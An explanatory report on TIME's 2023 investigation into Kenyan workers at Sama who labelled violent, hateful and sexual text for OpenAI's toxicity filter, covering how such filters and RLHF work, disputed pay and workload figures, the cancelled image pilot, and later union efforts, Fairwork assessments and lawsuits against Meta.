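# TIME's report on the Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI

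## Why OpenAI needed labelled toxic text, and whom it hired

On 18 January 2023 the American magazine TIME published an investigation into workers in Nairobi who had labelled violent, hateful and sexual text for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Billy Perrigo (2023) reported that the outsourcing firm Sama employed the workers and paid them about $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax. All four workers he interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally.

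The workers' job was data labelling, which means attaching categories to examples, such as passages of text, so that a model can learn from them. OpenAI wanted the labels for a toxicity filter, a model that detects violent, hateful or sexual content. It needed the filter because of how it had trained GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT.

### Abusive text in GPT-3's training data

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in text that people have written. Most of GPT-3's text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from the archive and kept 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. They selected pages by their similarity to collections they considered high-quality,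 so a fluent, well-structured page could pass even if it was abusive.

Next-token prediction doesn't favour civil continuations over abusive ones, so the model reproduces both. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They split about 100,000 sentences from the web in half, gave the first halves to five language models and collected 25 continuations of each from every model. An automated tool, Perspective API, then estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for half of the harmless openings and 87% of the toxic ones. A single attempt would have produced toxic text much less often, but a company that sells access to a model for large numbers of requests has to plan for toxic outputs.

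The same researchers traced the problem to the training text. They scored the roughly eight million web documents used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, and rated 4.3% of them, or about 340,000, as toxic. OpenAI had already excluded a list of offensive forums from that collection, and it used an expanded version for GPT-3.

People could not have cleaned this material by hand. Perrigo estimated that it would take a team of hundreds decades, and a rough calculation supports him. If a token is about three quarters of a word, 400 billion tokens are 300 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 10,000 years to read them, so a team of 300 would need about 33. Gehman and colleagues used an automated scorer for the same reason, though they had only about 80 gigabytes to examine.

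The report from a workshop on GPT-3, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), lists changing the training data, training a separate model to filter the language model's output, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as distinct remedies for harmful bias. OpenAI later used all three, and it used the Kenyan workers' labels for the first two.

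### Making a toxicity filter

Social media companies had already built such filters to help with content moderation, which means reviewing what users post and removing what breaks a platform's rules. OpenAI published its own method in August 2022, in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, and is mostly about the labels.

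The researchers first defined five main categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. They divided the first three by severity. The most severe grades were sexual content involving minors, hateful content that threatens or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence. The filter was not meant to catch sex education, hateful remarks quoted in order to criticise them, or neutral accounts of violence.

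Next, people label passages according to these definitions. They may disagree about an invented message such as "I am going to destroy you on Saturday. Bring your own chess set." One labeller marks it as violence because the definition covers threats, while another marks it as harmless because the threat concerns a board game. If both labels enter the training data, the model learns from contradictory examples. Markov and colleagues held regular calibration sessions over cases where labellers and OpenAI's auditors disagreed, and rewrote the instructions afterwards. For this message, they might add a rule that a boast about a game is not a threat, with the message as an example.

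Someone also has to choose which passages to label, and choosing at random wastes most of the labellers' time. In the researchers' test, only 3.4% of passages drawn at random from OpenAI's customer traffic received any undesired label. They therefore used active learning, in which the current version of the model scores a large pool of text and selects passages that look toxic or that it cannot classify with confidence. About 40% of the passages selected this way received an undesired label. This makes labelling more efficient, but it also means that labellers read far more disturbing text per hour.

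In the third step, the researchers took a small GPT model already trained on a large body of text and gave it eight outputs, one for each main category and one for each of the three severe grades. Each output scores a passage between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model's internal values until the scores match the human labels as closely as possible.

In one experiment, OpenAI researchers trained a model on about 90,000 public examples and 69,000 artificial ones, then added 60,000 labelled passages from real traffic. They scored the filter from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines its performance at every possible threshold. With the added passages, the score rose from 0.55 to 0.84 for hateful content and from 0.09 to 0.62 for self-harm. The test passages came from the same traffic, which favours the added data, but the filter would have to handle that traffic, and public datasets were a poor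 substitute for it.

The system acts on a message only if its score is above a threshold that someone has set. Suppose the filter gives the chess message 0.6 for violence. A threshold of 0.5 would block it, which is a false positive. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would let it through, but a real threat that scored 0.65 would also get through, which is a false negative.

The trade-off is between precision, the share of flagged passages that deserve the flag, and recall, the share of toxic passages that the filter catches. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 passages, 40 are violent. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags 50 passages, 35 of them correctly, so precision is 70% and recall is 87.5%. At 0.7, it flags 30, 27 of them correctly, so precision rises to 90% and recall falls to 67.5%. The F1 score, a common summary equal to twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, is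 0.78 in the first case and 0.77 in the second. Because the scores are nearly equal, the choice depends on whether wrongly flagged or missed passages do more harm in the product.

The last step is to look for errors in the labels and the model. Accuracy is a bad guide to a labeller's work because about 97% of random passages were harmless, so a person who marked everything as harmless would almost always be right. For each category, Markov and colleagues instead checked ten passages that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the model had scored above 50%, and computed F1 against the auditors' answers.

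The researchers found that the model gave high hate scores to text containing a hash sign, apparently because many of the hateful examples in its training data were tweets. It also tended to score harmless sentences as hateful when they mentioned groups that are often targets of hate. The researchers wrote new examples to correct such faults and retrained the model, though they acknowledged that some of the bias remained.

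### What OpenAI did with the filter, and whose labels it used

OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's employees in Kenya had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which OpenAI eventually built into ChatGPT. It said their work had also helped its efforts to remove toxic data from the training sets of tools like ChatGPT. Those sets are too large for people to check by hand, so people label tens of thousands of passages, and a filter trained on those labels checks billions.

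In August 2022 OpenAI also offered outside developers a free filtering service, the Moderation endpoint. It announced the service in *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022), along with the release of Markov and colleagues' paper. In its launch post for ChatGPT that November, OpenAI wrote that it was using the service to warn about or block some unsafe content, and that it expected some false negatives and positives.

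Sama's workers may have labelled some of the data in the 2022 paper, but no published evidence shows that they did. The dates fit, since Sama did the work between November 2021 and March 2022. The subjects also fit. Sama's teams labelled sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, which correspond to three of the paper's five main categories. But Markov and colleagues refer to "data vendors" and thank "data workers" without naming a company or a country. Perrigo noted that OpenAI does not disclose its outsourcing partners and that other firms may have worked on the same project. Markov and colleagues write that counsellors vetted all the labellers beforehand, that the vendors gave them access to mental health support, and that they could opt out at any time. Because the vendors are anonymous, nobody can test those assurances directly against what Sama's workers told TIME.

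### RLHF and the InstructGPT labellers

RLHF trains a model towards the answers that people rate higher. OpenAI set out its version in March 2022, in a paper on InstructGPT, a family of GPT-3 models that it had trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, worked in three stages:

1. Labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
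2. Labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The difference between two scores stands for the log-odds that a labeller would prefer the first answer. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means a probability of about 73%.
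3. The language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the model of the first stage.

Someone who labels for a filter decides which category a passage belongs to, and these labels train a separate model that checks text. The filter doesn't change the language model itself, though the company can also use it to clean the training data for a later one. In RLHF, people write answers or judge which of several is best, and their work changes how the language model responds.

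The InstructGPT labellers handled some similar material. Some of the prompts were sensitive, and the labellers also noted whether an answer contained sexual or violent content. But OpenAI trained the reward model on their rankings.

Models trained with RLHF still needed a filter. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. Without that request it did no better than GPT-3, and when the prompt asked for toxic text it was more toxic. During training, the researchers had told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first.

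Ouyang and colleagues are more open about whom they hired. They recruited about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and chose those who did well on a screening test that included recognising sensitive content. Most lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. Nineteen answered an anonymous survey. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. None gave their nationality as Kenyan, and about nine in ten agreed that their pay was fair. Fewer than half of the team responded, so it could still have included a Kenyan contractor, and the paper covers InstructGPT, not who later rated answers for ChatGPT. But Sama is not one of the two sources of labour it names. The workers TIME described sorted passages into categories of abuse for a filter, although writers often cite their work as an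 example of RLHF labour.

### Sama

Sama was already known for impact sourcing when OpenAI hired it. This meant outsourcing work to people in poor communities with the stated aim of raising their incomes. The entrepreneur Leila Janah founded the company in San Francisco in 2008 as a non-profit called Samasource. It took large data projects from technology companies and split them into small tasks that people with basic English could do after a few weeks of training. Janah called this "microwork".

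In 2019 Samasource became a for-profit business, with the original non-profit as a shareholder, but its marketing still centred on its social purpose. Perrigo reported that by the time of TIME's investigation, Sama employed people in Kenya, Uganda and India, labelled data for clients including Google, Meta and Microsoft, and described itself as an "ethical AI" company. It claimed to have helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty, but a headcount alone doesn't show what those people earned before, which poverty line Sama applied or how long the improvement lasted.

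Sama's Nairobi operation also moderated content for Facebook under a separate contract, reviewing images and videos that users had posted. Sama's teams for OpenAI worked on text passages, which OpenAI began sending in November 2021.

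## The Sama contracts, November 2021 to March 2022

Perrigo worked from hundreds of pages of internal Sama and OpenAI documents, including payslips, and from interviews with the four workers, who spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. He told the Columbia Journalism Review in an interview, *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023), that after publishing an earlier story about Sama's content moderation for Facebook, he learned that OpenAI had also been a client. OpenAI released ChatGPT while he was still reporting.

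Perrigo took the value of the contracts, the price OpenAI paid and the details of a separate image project from documents. He relied on four workers for his account of the daily workload, the counselling and the harm. They were about a ninth of the workforce he described, and people who agree to talk to a reporter may have had a worse time than their colleagues. In statements to him, OpenAI and Sama disputed much of what the workers said, but Sama defended the price without challenging the figure, and OpenAI confirmed that it had received the images.

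### Terms and pay

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers formed three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The Wall Street Journal podcast episode *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023) later put the number of workers at about 50.

OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. A later television report, transcribed in Rev's *Training AI Takes a Heavy Toll on Kenyans*, cited documents with the same figure and described it as a rate per worker.

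Most of the workers were agents, Sama's most junior grade of labeller. According to three employees, an agent's basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month. Agents also received a monthly bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, and commission if they met targets for accuracy and speed. Perrigo reported that they earned at least $1.32 an hour after tax, rising to $1.44 if they exceeded every target. Quality analysts, who were more senior and checked the agents' work, could earn up to $2 an hour after tax.

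The monthly and hourly figures are hard to reconcile. Salary and bonus come to $240 a month. TIME's earlier investigation of Sama's Facebook moderators, *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, assumed a 45-hour week, or about 195 hours a month. On that basis, $240 a month is $1.23 an hour before tax, less than the $1.32 that agents supposedly kept after tax. Perhaps the $1.32 includes some commission or is based on a shorter month.

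The dollar figures also depend on the exchange rate. In March 2022, when the OpenAI work was ending, Perrigo (2022) converted 20,000 shillings to $176 in *Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise*. At that rate, an agent's basic salary was worth about $185, not $170. If he also used the later, weaker rate for the hourly wages, the article's $1.32 was worth about $1.43 when the workers earned it.

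Sama told TIME that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax. The bottom of that range is close to the adjusted figure for agents, so the two sides may disagree very little about the lowest pay, but they differ much more about the highest. Sama declined to say which jobs paid close to $3.74. If the range included team leaders, it could be accurate even if no agent earned close to that amount.

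By Perrigo's figures, workers took home between 11% and 16% of the billing rate. Sama replied that the $12.50 covered all its costs, including infrastructure, salaries and benefits, as well as the quality analysts and team leaders assigned to the project. If Sama billed only for the agents' hours, counting those extra wages would raise the workers' share. For example, if one analyst on $2 an hour checked the work of five agents on $1.44, each billed hour would have to cover another 40 cents of wages, and the workers' combined share would be about 15%. Taxes, benefits, team leaders, offices, management and any profit would come out of the rest. Neither company has published a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much was profit.

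A Sama spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that the company set wages by a recognised formula for a living wage, the estimated pay needed for a decent basic standard of living in a given place. An OpenAI spokesman told the Journal that his company hadn't known the workers received only a small fraction of the fee. OpenAI had also said that it believed it was paying its Sama contractors $12.50 an hour, according to TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*. If "contractors" meant the individual labellers, OpenAI had misunderstood its own agreement, because it had agreed to pay that rate to Sama. Any client of an outsourcing firm should expect the firm to keep part of the fee, though OpenAI may well not have known how much.

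### Workload

Three of the employees told TIME that Sama expected them to read and label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said it asked for 70. A nine-hour shift without breaks would allow 2.2 to 3.6 minutes per passage by the workers' figures and 7.7 minutes by Sama's.

The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Reading 1,000 words at 250 words a minute takes four minutes, not counting the time to choose a label. A worker with a target of 250 passages a shift could therefore keep up only if most of them were short, while a target of 70 would have been manageable even with long passages.

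Both figures could be right for different months. The Wall Street Journal reported that the passages were at first no more than two sentences long and later grew to five or six paragraphs, so Sama may have lowered the target as they grew. But no one has published the written targets. A former team leader has since given an even higher figure of 250 to 350 pages a day (Wangari, 2024, *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*).

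OpenAI's payments provide another check. Because Sama cancelled the contracts early, OpenAI didn't pay the full $200,000, and it put their value at "about $150,000 over the course of the partnership". At $12.50 an hour, that covers 12,000 hours, or about 330 hours for each of 36 workers, which is a little over seven weeks of full-time work. But the project lasted about five months. If all 36 had worked on it full time throughout, they would have worked roughly 35,000 hours and OpenAI would have owed about $440,000.

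TIME does not explain the gap. Some workers may have joined late or divided their time between clients, and Sama may not have billed for the analysts' hours. The original terms have a similar gap, since $200,000 would have paid for only 16,000 hours over a planned year. It is therefore unsafe to assume that three dozen people read this material full-time from November to March.

The 12,000 hours, which amount to about 1,330 nine-hour shifts, are also relevant to the dispute about targets. The teams would have got through about 93,000 passages at Sama's figure of 70 a shift, or between 200,000 and 330,000 at the workers' figures of 150 to 250. Perrigo reported that OpenAI sent tens of thousands, which is closer to the total implied by Sama's figure. This supports Sama only weakly, because the workers' figures would fit just as well if two or three people labelled each passage or if analysts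 reread many of them.

OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health care. That doesn't contradict the workers, who were describing what Sama expected of them.

### Harm and counselling

One of the four workers told Perrigo that he had recurring visions after reading a graphic account of sexual abuse. "That was torture," he said. He read similar passages throughout the week, and by Friday he could not stop picturing them.

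Perrigo told CJR that he had been used to interviewing moderators who watched videos, and that the danger of reading text was less obvious to him at first. One of his sources explained that the content seeps into the mind after days, weeks and months of reading, and is then impossible to get rid of. Perrigo had seen many of the passages himself and called them "pretty grim".

Labellers could not protect themselves by skimming, because the right category might depend on a detail. In early March 2022, one of them was labelling a long, explicit story that began with a clear rape but later became ambiguous about consent. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The document containing her question shows no answer, and OpenAI declined to comment on it.

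The evidence of harm is the workers' own descriptions. Perrigo's article cites no diagnoses for the four and no survey of their colleagues, so it can't show how common such harm was. It does establish what they had to read, which makes their accounts easy to believe. Other members of the teams later described similar symptoms under their own names.

Sama offered sessions with "wellness" counsellors. All four workers said these sessions were unhelpful, and that they were rare because of the pressure to be productive. Two said they could attend only in groups, and one said that managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama said it was "incorrect" that workers had only group sessions. It said they were entitled to both individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, who were available at any time.

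Workers can be formally entitled to sessions even if a manager won't release them from work to attend. Sama's statement, as Perrigo reported it, did not address the refused requests or the claim that sessions were rare. Attendance records would settle much of this, but Sama has not published any.

OpenAI told TIME that its "previous understanding" was that Sama offered individual counselling, limited workers' exposure to explicit content, let them opt out of any work without penalty, and gave sensitive material only to specially trained workers. The wording suggests that OpenAI had relied on assurances. OpenAI told TheWrap that it had chosen Sama partly for its commitment to good practices, and that it had asked Sama for more information about working conditions. Sama replied that it was leaving content moderation.

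### The image pilot

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot for a different OpenAI project, apparently unrelated to ChatGPT. Its staff were to collect sexual and violent images, some of them illegal under US law, and deliver them to OpenAI. OpenAI did not tell Perrigo what it wanted the images for, beyond saying that labelling harmful images was a necessary step in making its tools safer. OpenAI was developing image generators at the time.

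According to a billing document, Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images that month and OpenAI paid $787.50 for them, or about 56 cents each. That is exactly the price of 63 hours at the billing rate for text, so Sama may have charged for the time its staff spent collecting the images. The document listed some of the images as C4, OpenAI's internal label for child sexual abuse, and others under categories for other severe sexual content and for graphic death or injury.

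Sama said that its agreement to collect images had not mentioned illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" referring to "some illegal categories" only after work had begun. Sama's East African team raised concerns with executives, and the company ended the pilot immediately. Sama also acknowledged that the employees dealing with OpenAI had not put the request through the proper channels, and it dismissed them.

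OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication. It said it had never intended anyone to collect C4 images, did not need them for its filters and told its employees to avoid them. It also said that once Sama reported what it had tried to collect, OpenAI made clear that it didn't want the material.

OpenAI's two statements to TIME are hard to reconcile. It first confirmed that it had received 1,400 images, including some in the C4 category. It later said that it had not opened or viewed the images and so could not confirm whether any were C4. Perhaps the first statement described only how Sama had labelled the files. If so, the billing document proves that Sama classified some images as child sexual abuse and charged for them, but not what the images showed.

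The two companies mainly disagree about what OpenAI asked for. Both accounts could be roughly true if someone at OpenAI sent Sama its complete list of categories without meaning to order images in every one, but OpenAI's account is false if the request was deliberate. The additional instructions would probably show which happened, but neither company has released them.

### Why the work ended early

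Within weeks of starting the pilot, Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, including the text labelling. Sama, its managers and its workers have given different reasons for this, and the order of events helps in judging them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | OpenAI begins sending text passages |
| February 2022, day unknown | Sama delivers the 1,400 images |
| 14 February 2022 | TIME publishes its investigation of Sama's Facebook moderation |
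| 17 February 2022 | Sama's chief executive tells senior colleagues that the OpenAI work will wind down |
| Late February 2022 | Human resources staff tell the labellers |
| March 2022 | Sama delivers its last labelled text |
| November 2022 | The contracts would have ended |

One worker recalled human resources staff saying that Sama made the decision because it did not want to expose its employees to such content again. Perrigo also attributes the cancellation to the traumatic nature of the work early in his article, before giving the other reasons. In October 2023 the chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, said that her African teams had supported taking on the OpenAI and Facebook contracts but that the work had been tougher than expected, according to Axios' *Sama's wins and losses training AI in Africa* (2023).

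Concern for the labellers doesn't explain the timing. They had been reading disturbing text for three months by then, and nothing published suggests that Sama learned anything new about its effects in mid-February. A spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that the company's leaders had been unaware of the project's psychological impact. If so, distress among the text labellers can't have motivated them. Sama also kept its Facebook moderators working on disturbing images and videos for another year.

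The image request fits the timing of the cancellation better, because both came in the same month. Sama told TIME that it gave notice on all its OpenAI projects when it stopped the image pilot. It gave the Wall Street Journal a similar reason in 2023, saying it had ended a one-year contract after five months because of a dispute over a related project. In 2024, Sama told Wangari that it "did not complete its pilot project with OpenAI". That describes the image work, but not the three contracts under which Sama had delivered labelled text for months.

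All four workers Perrigo interviewed said managers gave them yet another reason for the decision, TIME's story about Facebook. Three days after the story appeared, Gonzalez wrote to a group of executives, "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work." Internal messages from the period show Sama's leadership in San Francisco trying to limit the damage from the story. A Lufthansa subsidiary asked Sama to remove evidence of their relationship from its website, and later stopped doing business with the company.

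Sama dropped OpenAI but kept Facebook, the client the story was about. About two weeks after publication, it told the Facebook moderators that it would raise their pay by between 30% and 50%, Perrigo reported. Sama could still have dropped OpenAI to reduce the risk of further bad publicity, since doing so meant losing much less money. The Facebook contract was worth $3.9 million, nearly 20 times as much as the OpenAI contracts.

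Sama most likely ended the work because of both February events. The image request gave it a reason to leave OpenAI in particular, and the Facebook story made staying riskier. It isn't possible to tell which mattered more, because Sama has not disclosed when its East African team raised concerns. If the team did so before 14 February, Sama may already have been leaving when the story appeared. Gonzalez's message, as TIME quoted it, gives no reason for the decision.

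The labellers did not welcome the news. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," one of them recalled. Sama moved most of them to lower-paying projects without the $70 bonus for explicit content, which had made up 29% of an agent's combined salary and bonus. Others lost their jobs, though Perrigo does not say how many.

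## From publication to Sama's liquidation, 2023 to 2026

On 10 January 2023, eight days before TIME published its article, Sama told its Nairobi staff that it would stop moderating content for Facebook in March and from then on do only computer vision work (labelling images and video). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' conduct, reports that Sama attributed the decision to an economic climate that required "more efficient and streamlined business operations". Sama cut about 200 jobs, according to *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026).

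The people who lost their jobs were Facebook's moderators. OpenAI's labellers had finished ten months earlier, and for them the decision meant only that Sama would no longer take on the kind of text they had read. TIME's article can't have caused the decision, unless Sama was reacting to questions Perrigo had asked before publication. The Facebook contract had already led to one lawsuit against Sama, and in August 2023 Wendy Gonzalez, its chief executive, said publicly that she regretted taking the contract on.

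### Labellers who spoke under their own names

Perrigo's four sources were anonymous, but during 2023 former members of the OpenAI teams began speaking to reporters under their own names. Richard Mathenge, a former team leader, spoke to TheWrap, and Alex Kairu and Mophat Okinyi spoke to the Wall Street Journal. In August, Niamh Rowe interviewed Okinyi and others for the Guardian in *"It's destroyed me completely"* (2023).

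Okinyi had been a quality analyst on the team for sexual content. He told the Guardian that he read up to 700 passages a day, grew suspicious of the people around him and withdrew from them. His pregnant wife told him he had changed, and left him. These accounts described how the workers' lives went after the project ended, which TIME's article had mostly not covered.

His figure of 700 is far above the 150 to 250 that TIME's sources gave, and it would leave about 46 seconds for each passage in a nine-hour shift. He may have been describing his busiest days in the early months, when the passages were short. Checking an agent's label may also take less time than choosing one.

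Rowe also put the number of workers on the OpenAI account at 51, while TIME reported about three dozen. The higher figure could include everyone who passed through the teams, or team leaders and analysts. Divided among 51 people, the hours that OpenAI's payments would have covered come to a little over five weeks each, instead of seven.

The same few men appear in several of the later articles, and some may have been among Perrigo's anonymous sources, so the articles are not fully independent of one another. The men's accounts agree with his on the material and on how inadequate they found the counselling, but they come from a small part of the workforce.

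The CBS programme *60 Minutes* covered the story in November 2024. It treated Sama's projects for Meta and OpenAI together, so viewers could easily have mistaken descriptions of violent videos for descriptions of ChatGPT's training data. Karen Hao, one of the Journal's reporters on the story, wrote about Okinyi again in her book *Empire of AI* (2025), alongside data labellers in Venezuela, who had turned to the work during an economic collapse. The book gives the episode a longer history, but it builds on her earlier reporting, so it doesn't independently confirm what the Journal published.

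### The union and the petition to Parliament

In May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. The Communications Workers' Union of Kenya supported them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The highest count of people who had worked on OpenAI's text is about 50, so at least two thirds of the founders must have come from other projects. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes moderators for all three companies campaigning together that October.

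After the vote, the workers still had no one to bargain with at Sama, which had closed both kinds of project. In July 2023 four of OpenAI's former labellers turned to the National Assembly instead, asking it to investigate working conditions at Sama and the way foreign technology companies outsource such work to Kenya. They said Sama had not properly warned them about what they would be reading and had left them without adequate psychological care when the contract ended. They also wanted the law to recognise exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard.

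Wangari was still reporting on the call for an investigation in 2024. Parliament does not appear to have published any finding or recommendation in response. It did take up a bill on outsourcing, but the workers opposed it because it could reduce the industry's legal liability.

### Fairwork's two assessments

In 2023 Sama also invited Fairwork, a University of Oxford research project that scores employers, to assess its centres in Kenya and Uganda. The assessment concerned Sama as a whole and began after the company had stopped moderating content, so it can't confirm or refute what TIME reported about the OpenAI teams.

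Fairwork scores companies on five principles, with up to two points for each. A company can earn the second point only if it has earned the first, and researchers award a point only when they have enough evidence. A missing point may therefore mean either that conditions were bad or that the researchers had too little evidence to award it.

The 2023 assessment first gave Sama no points. Workers had described long hours, bullying, sexual harassment, a "culture of fear" and software that monitored their screens. Sama then supplied more evidence and made 24 changes or commitments, and its score rose to 5 out of 10. In the follow-up, Fairwork (2025) recorded another 22 changes or commitments but lowered the score to 3.

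| Principle | 2023, initially | 2023, after changes | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Conditions | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Contracts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Management | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Representation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Sama's score fell from 5 to 3 even though Fairwork found that some conditions had improved, including contracts, which now lasted as long as the projects they were for. In 2023 Fairwork had given credit for promises. In 2025 it set out to reward only existing policies and promises that had led to real improvements, and it couldn't confirm that Sama had kept seven of the 24 promises. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that work at Sama had become worse.

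Sama lost its second point for conditions because casual workers did not get the paid leave and health insurance that other staff had. The second point for pay depended on a living wage. In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya by 2.3%, from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings (about $238). It said it had calculated its pay using the Anker method, a widely used way to estimate a living wage.

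The Anker method starts from what a household needs. Fairwork objected that Sama had left the worker's dependants out of the cost of food, which is usually the largest expense in a poor household. To take invented figures, suppose food costs 6,000 shillings a month per person, and a family of four has the equivalent of one and a half full-time earners. Each earner then has to cover 16,000 shillings of food. If the calculation includes only the worker's own food, the wage is 10,000 shillings too low. An employer can therefore use a recognised formula and still set a wage that doesn't support a family. Fairwork found that Sama's wage floor was below independent estimates that include dependants, and workers told its researchers that they relied on loans.

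In dollars, the 2025 floor was almost the same as the $240 in salary and bonus that TIME reported for an agent on the OpenAI project. The 2025 floor was slightly better because it did not depend on a bonus for explicit material.

Some of the other findings resemble what the labellers had described. In 2025 workers said that meetings, corrections and wellness sessions could fall outside their paid hours. Unpaid sessions give workers a reason to skip counselling even when the employer offers it. After Fairwork raised the matter, Sama changed its overtime policy to count these activities as paid time, and Fairwork accepted the new policy as enough for the first pay point. That was generous, because a change made during the assessment had hardly had time to affect anyone's pay.

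Sama still gave no permanent contracts in October 2025, even to people who had worked there for years. Between contracts, it could put workers on "the bench", where they waited without wages or benefits for a possible renewal. Several said that fear of the bench kept them from complaining. One worker said freedom of speech was "there on paper but not in practice". Sama had adopted a policy on freedom of association but recognised no independent body of workers.

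Fairwork interviewed 32 people for the follow-up, out of more than 3,000 workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda. It found them through unions, worker organisations, other contacts and a public call on social media, which probably attracted people with complaints. The interviews are good evidence that certain practices existed, but they don't reliably show how common those practices were. Sama could have helped to settle that, but it did not give the researchers access to its sites or approve a survey of all its staff.

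### The lawsuits against Meta and Sama

Four related Kenyan lawsuits concern work for Meta or posts on Facebook, and none concerns the labelling for OpenAI. Nothias describes the first three in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. Former Sama workers brought the fourth in 2026.

| Suit | Who brought it | Subject | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator | Human trafficking, working conditions and union-busting | Court postponed a ruling due on 12 February 2026 |
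| December 2022 | Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group | Hateful Facebook posts during the war in Tigray | Hearing set for 12 November 2026 |
| March 2023 | 183 former Facebook moderators | Unfair dismissal and discriminatory hiring | Court postponed a ruling due on 12 February 2026 |
| Reported August 2026 | 30 former Sama workers | Labelling and reviewing data for Meta's AI | Newly filed |

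Motaung had led an attempt to unionise Sama's Facebook moderators in 2019. According to Vota, Sama wrote in his dismissal letter that he had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. The 183 moderators lost their jobs when Sama gave up the Facebook contract in 2023. They argue that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

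Meta's main defence has been that it is not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya called it their "true employer", partly because they worked with Facebook's own software. Foxglove, a British campaign group that supports the plaintiffs, presented this in *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) as a decision that Facebook was legally responsible for them. The judge made the finding in interim orders, so it didn't settle the case. Mediation that autumn failed. In December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt, as DW reported.

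In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both moderators' cases to go ahead in Kenya. ABC News reported that the dismissed moderators wanted $1.6 billion, but Nothias says 1.6 billion was sought for a restitution fund in the Ethiopian suit. The labour court was due to rule in both moderators' cases in February 2026 but postponed the rulings without setting a new date, according to allAfrica (2026). By then Motaung had been waiting almost four years, and neither case had come to trial.

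The moderators have medical evidence of a kind nobody has published for OpenAI's labellers. Odongo (2026), in *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, reports that a senior psychiatrist in Nairobi diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder, anxiety or depression. In 81% of those he evaluated, the post-traumatic stress was severe or extremely severe. The people he examined were suing, and their side presented these findings in court, so the percentage may not hold for all moderators. It is even weaker evidence about people who read text for a few months, because the moderators watched videos of real killings and abuse, some of them for years.

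The Ethiopian suit is about content that Facebook left on its platform. The petitioners allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hatred, including posts that preceded the murder of one petitioner's father. Sama is relevant mainly because it ran Facebook's content review centre in Nairobi. The High Court accepted the case because the centre was there when the petitioners filed it, as Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*.

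The 2026 suit concerns work closer to data labelling. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) reports that the workers classified and transcribed images, audio and video for Meta, including footage from its Ray-Ban smart glasses. They allege that Sama gave them sexual and violent material outside their job descriptions and used confidentiality agreements to silence them. They want 3.6 billion shillings, or 100 million each, although 100 million for each of 30 people would total 3 billion.

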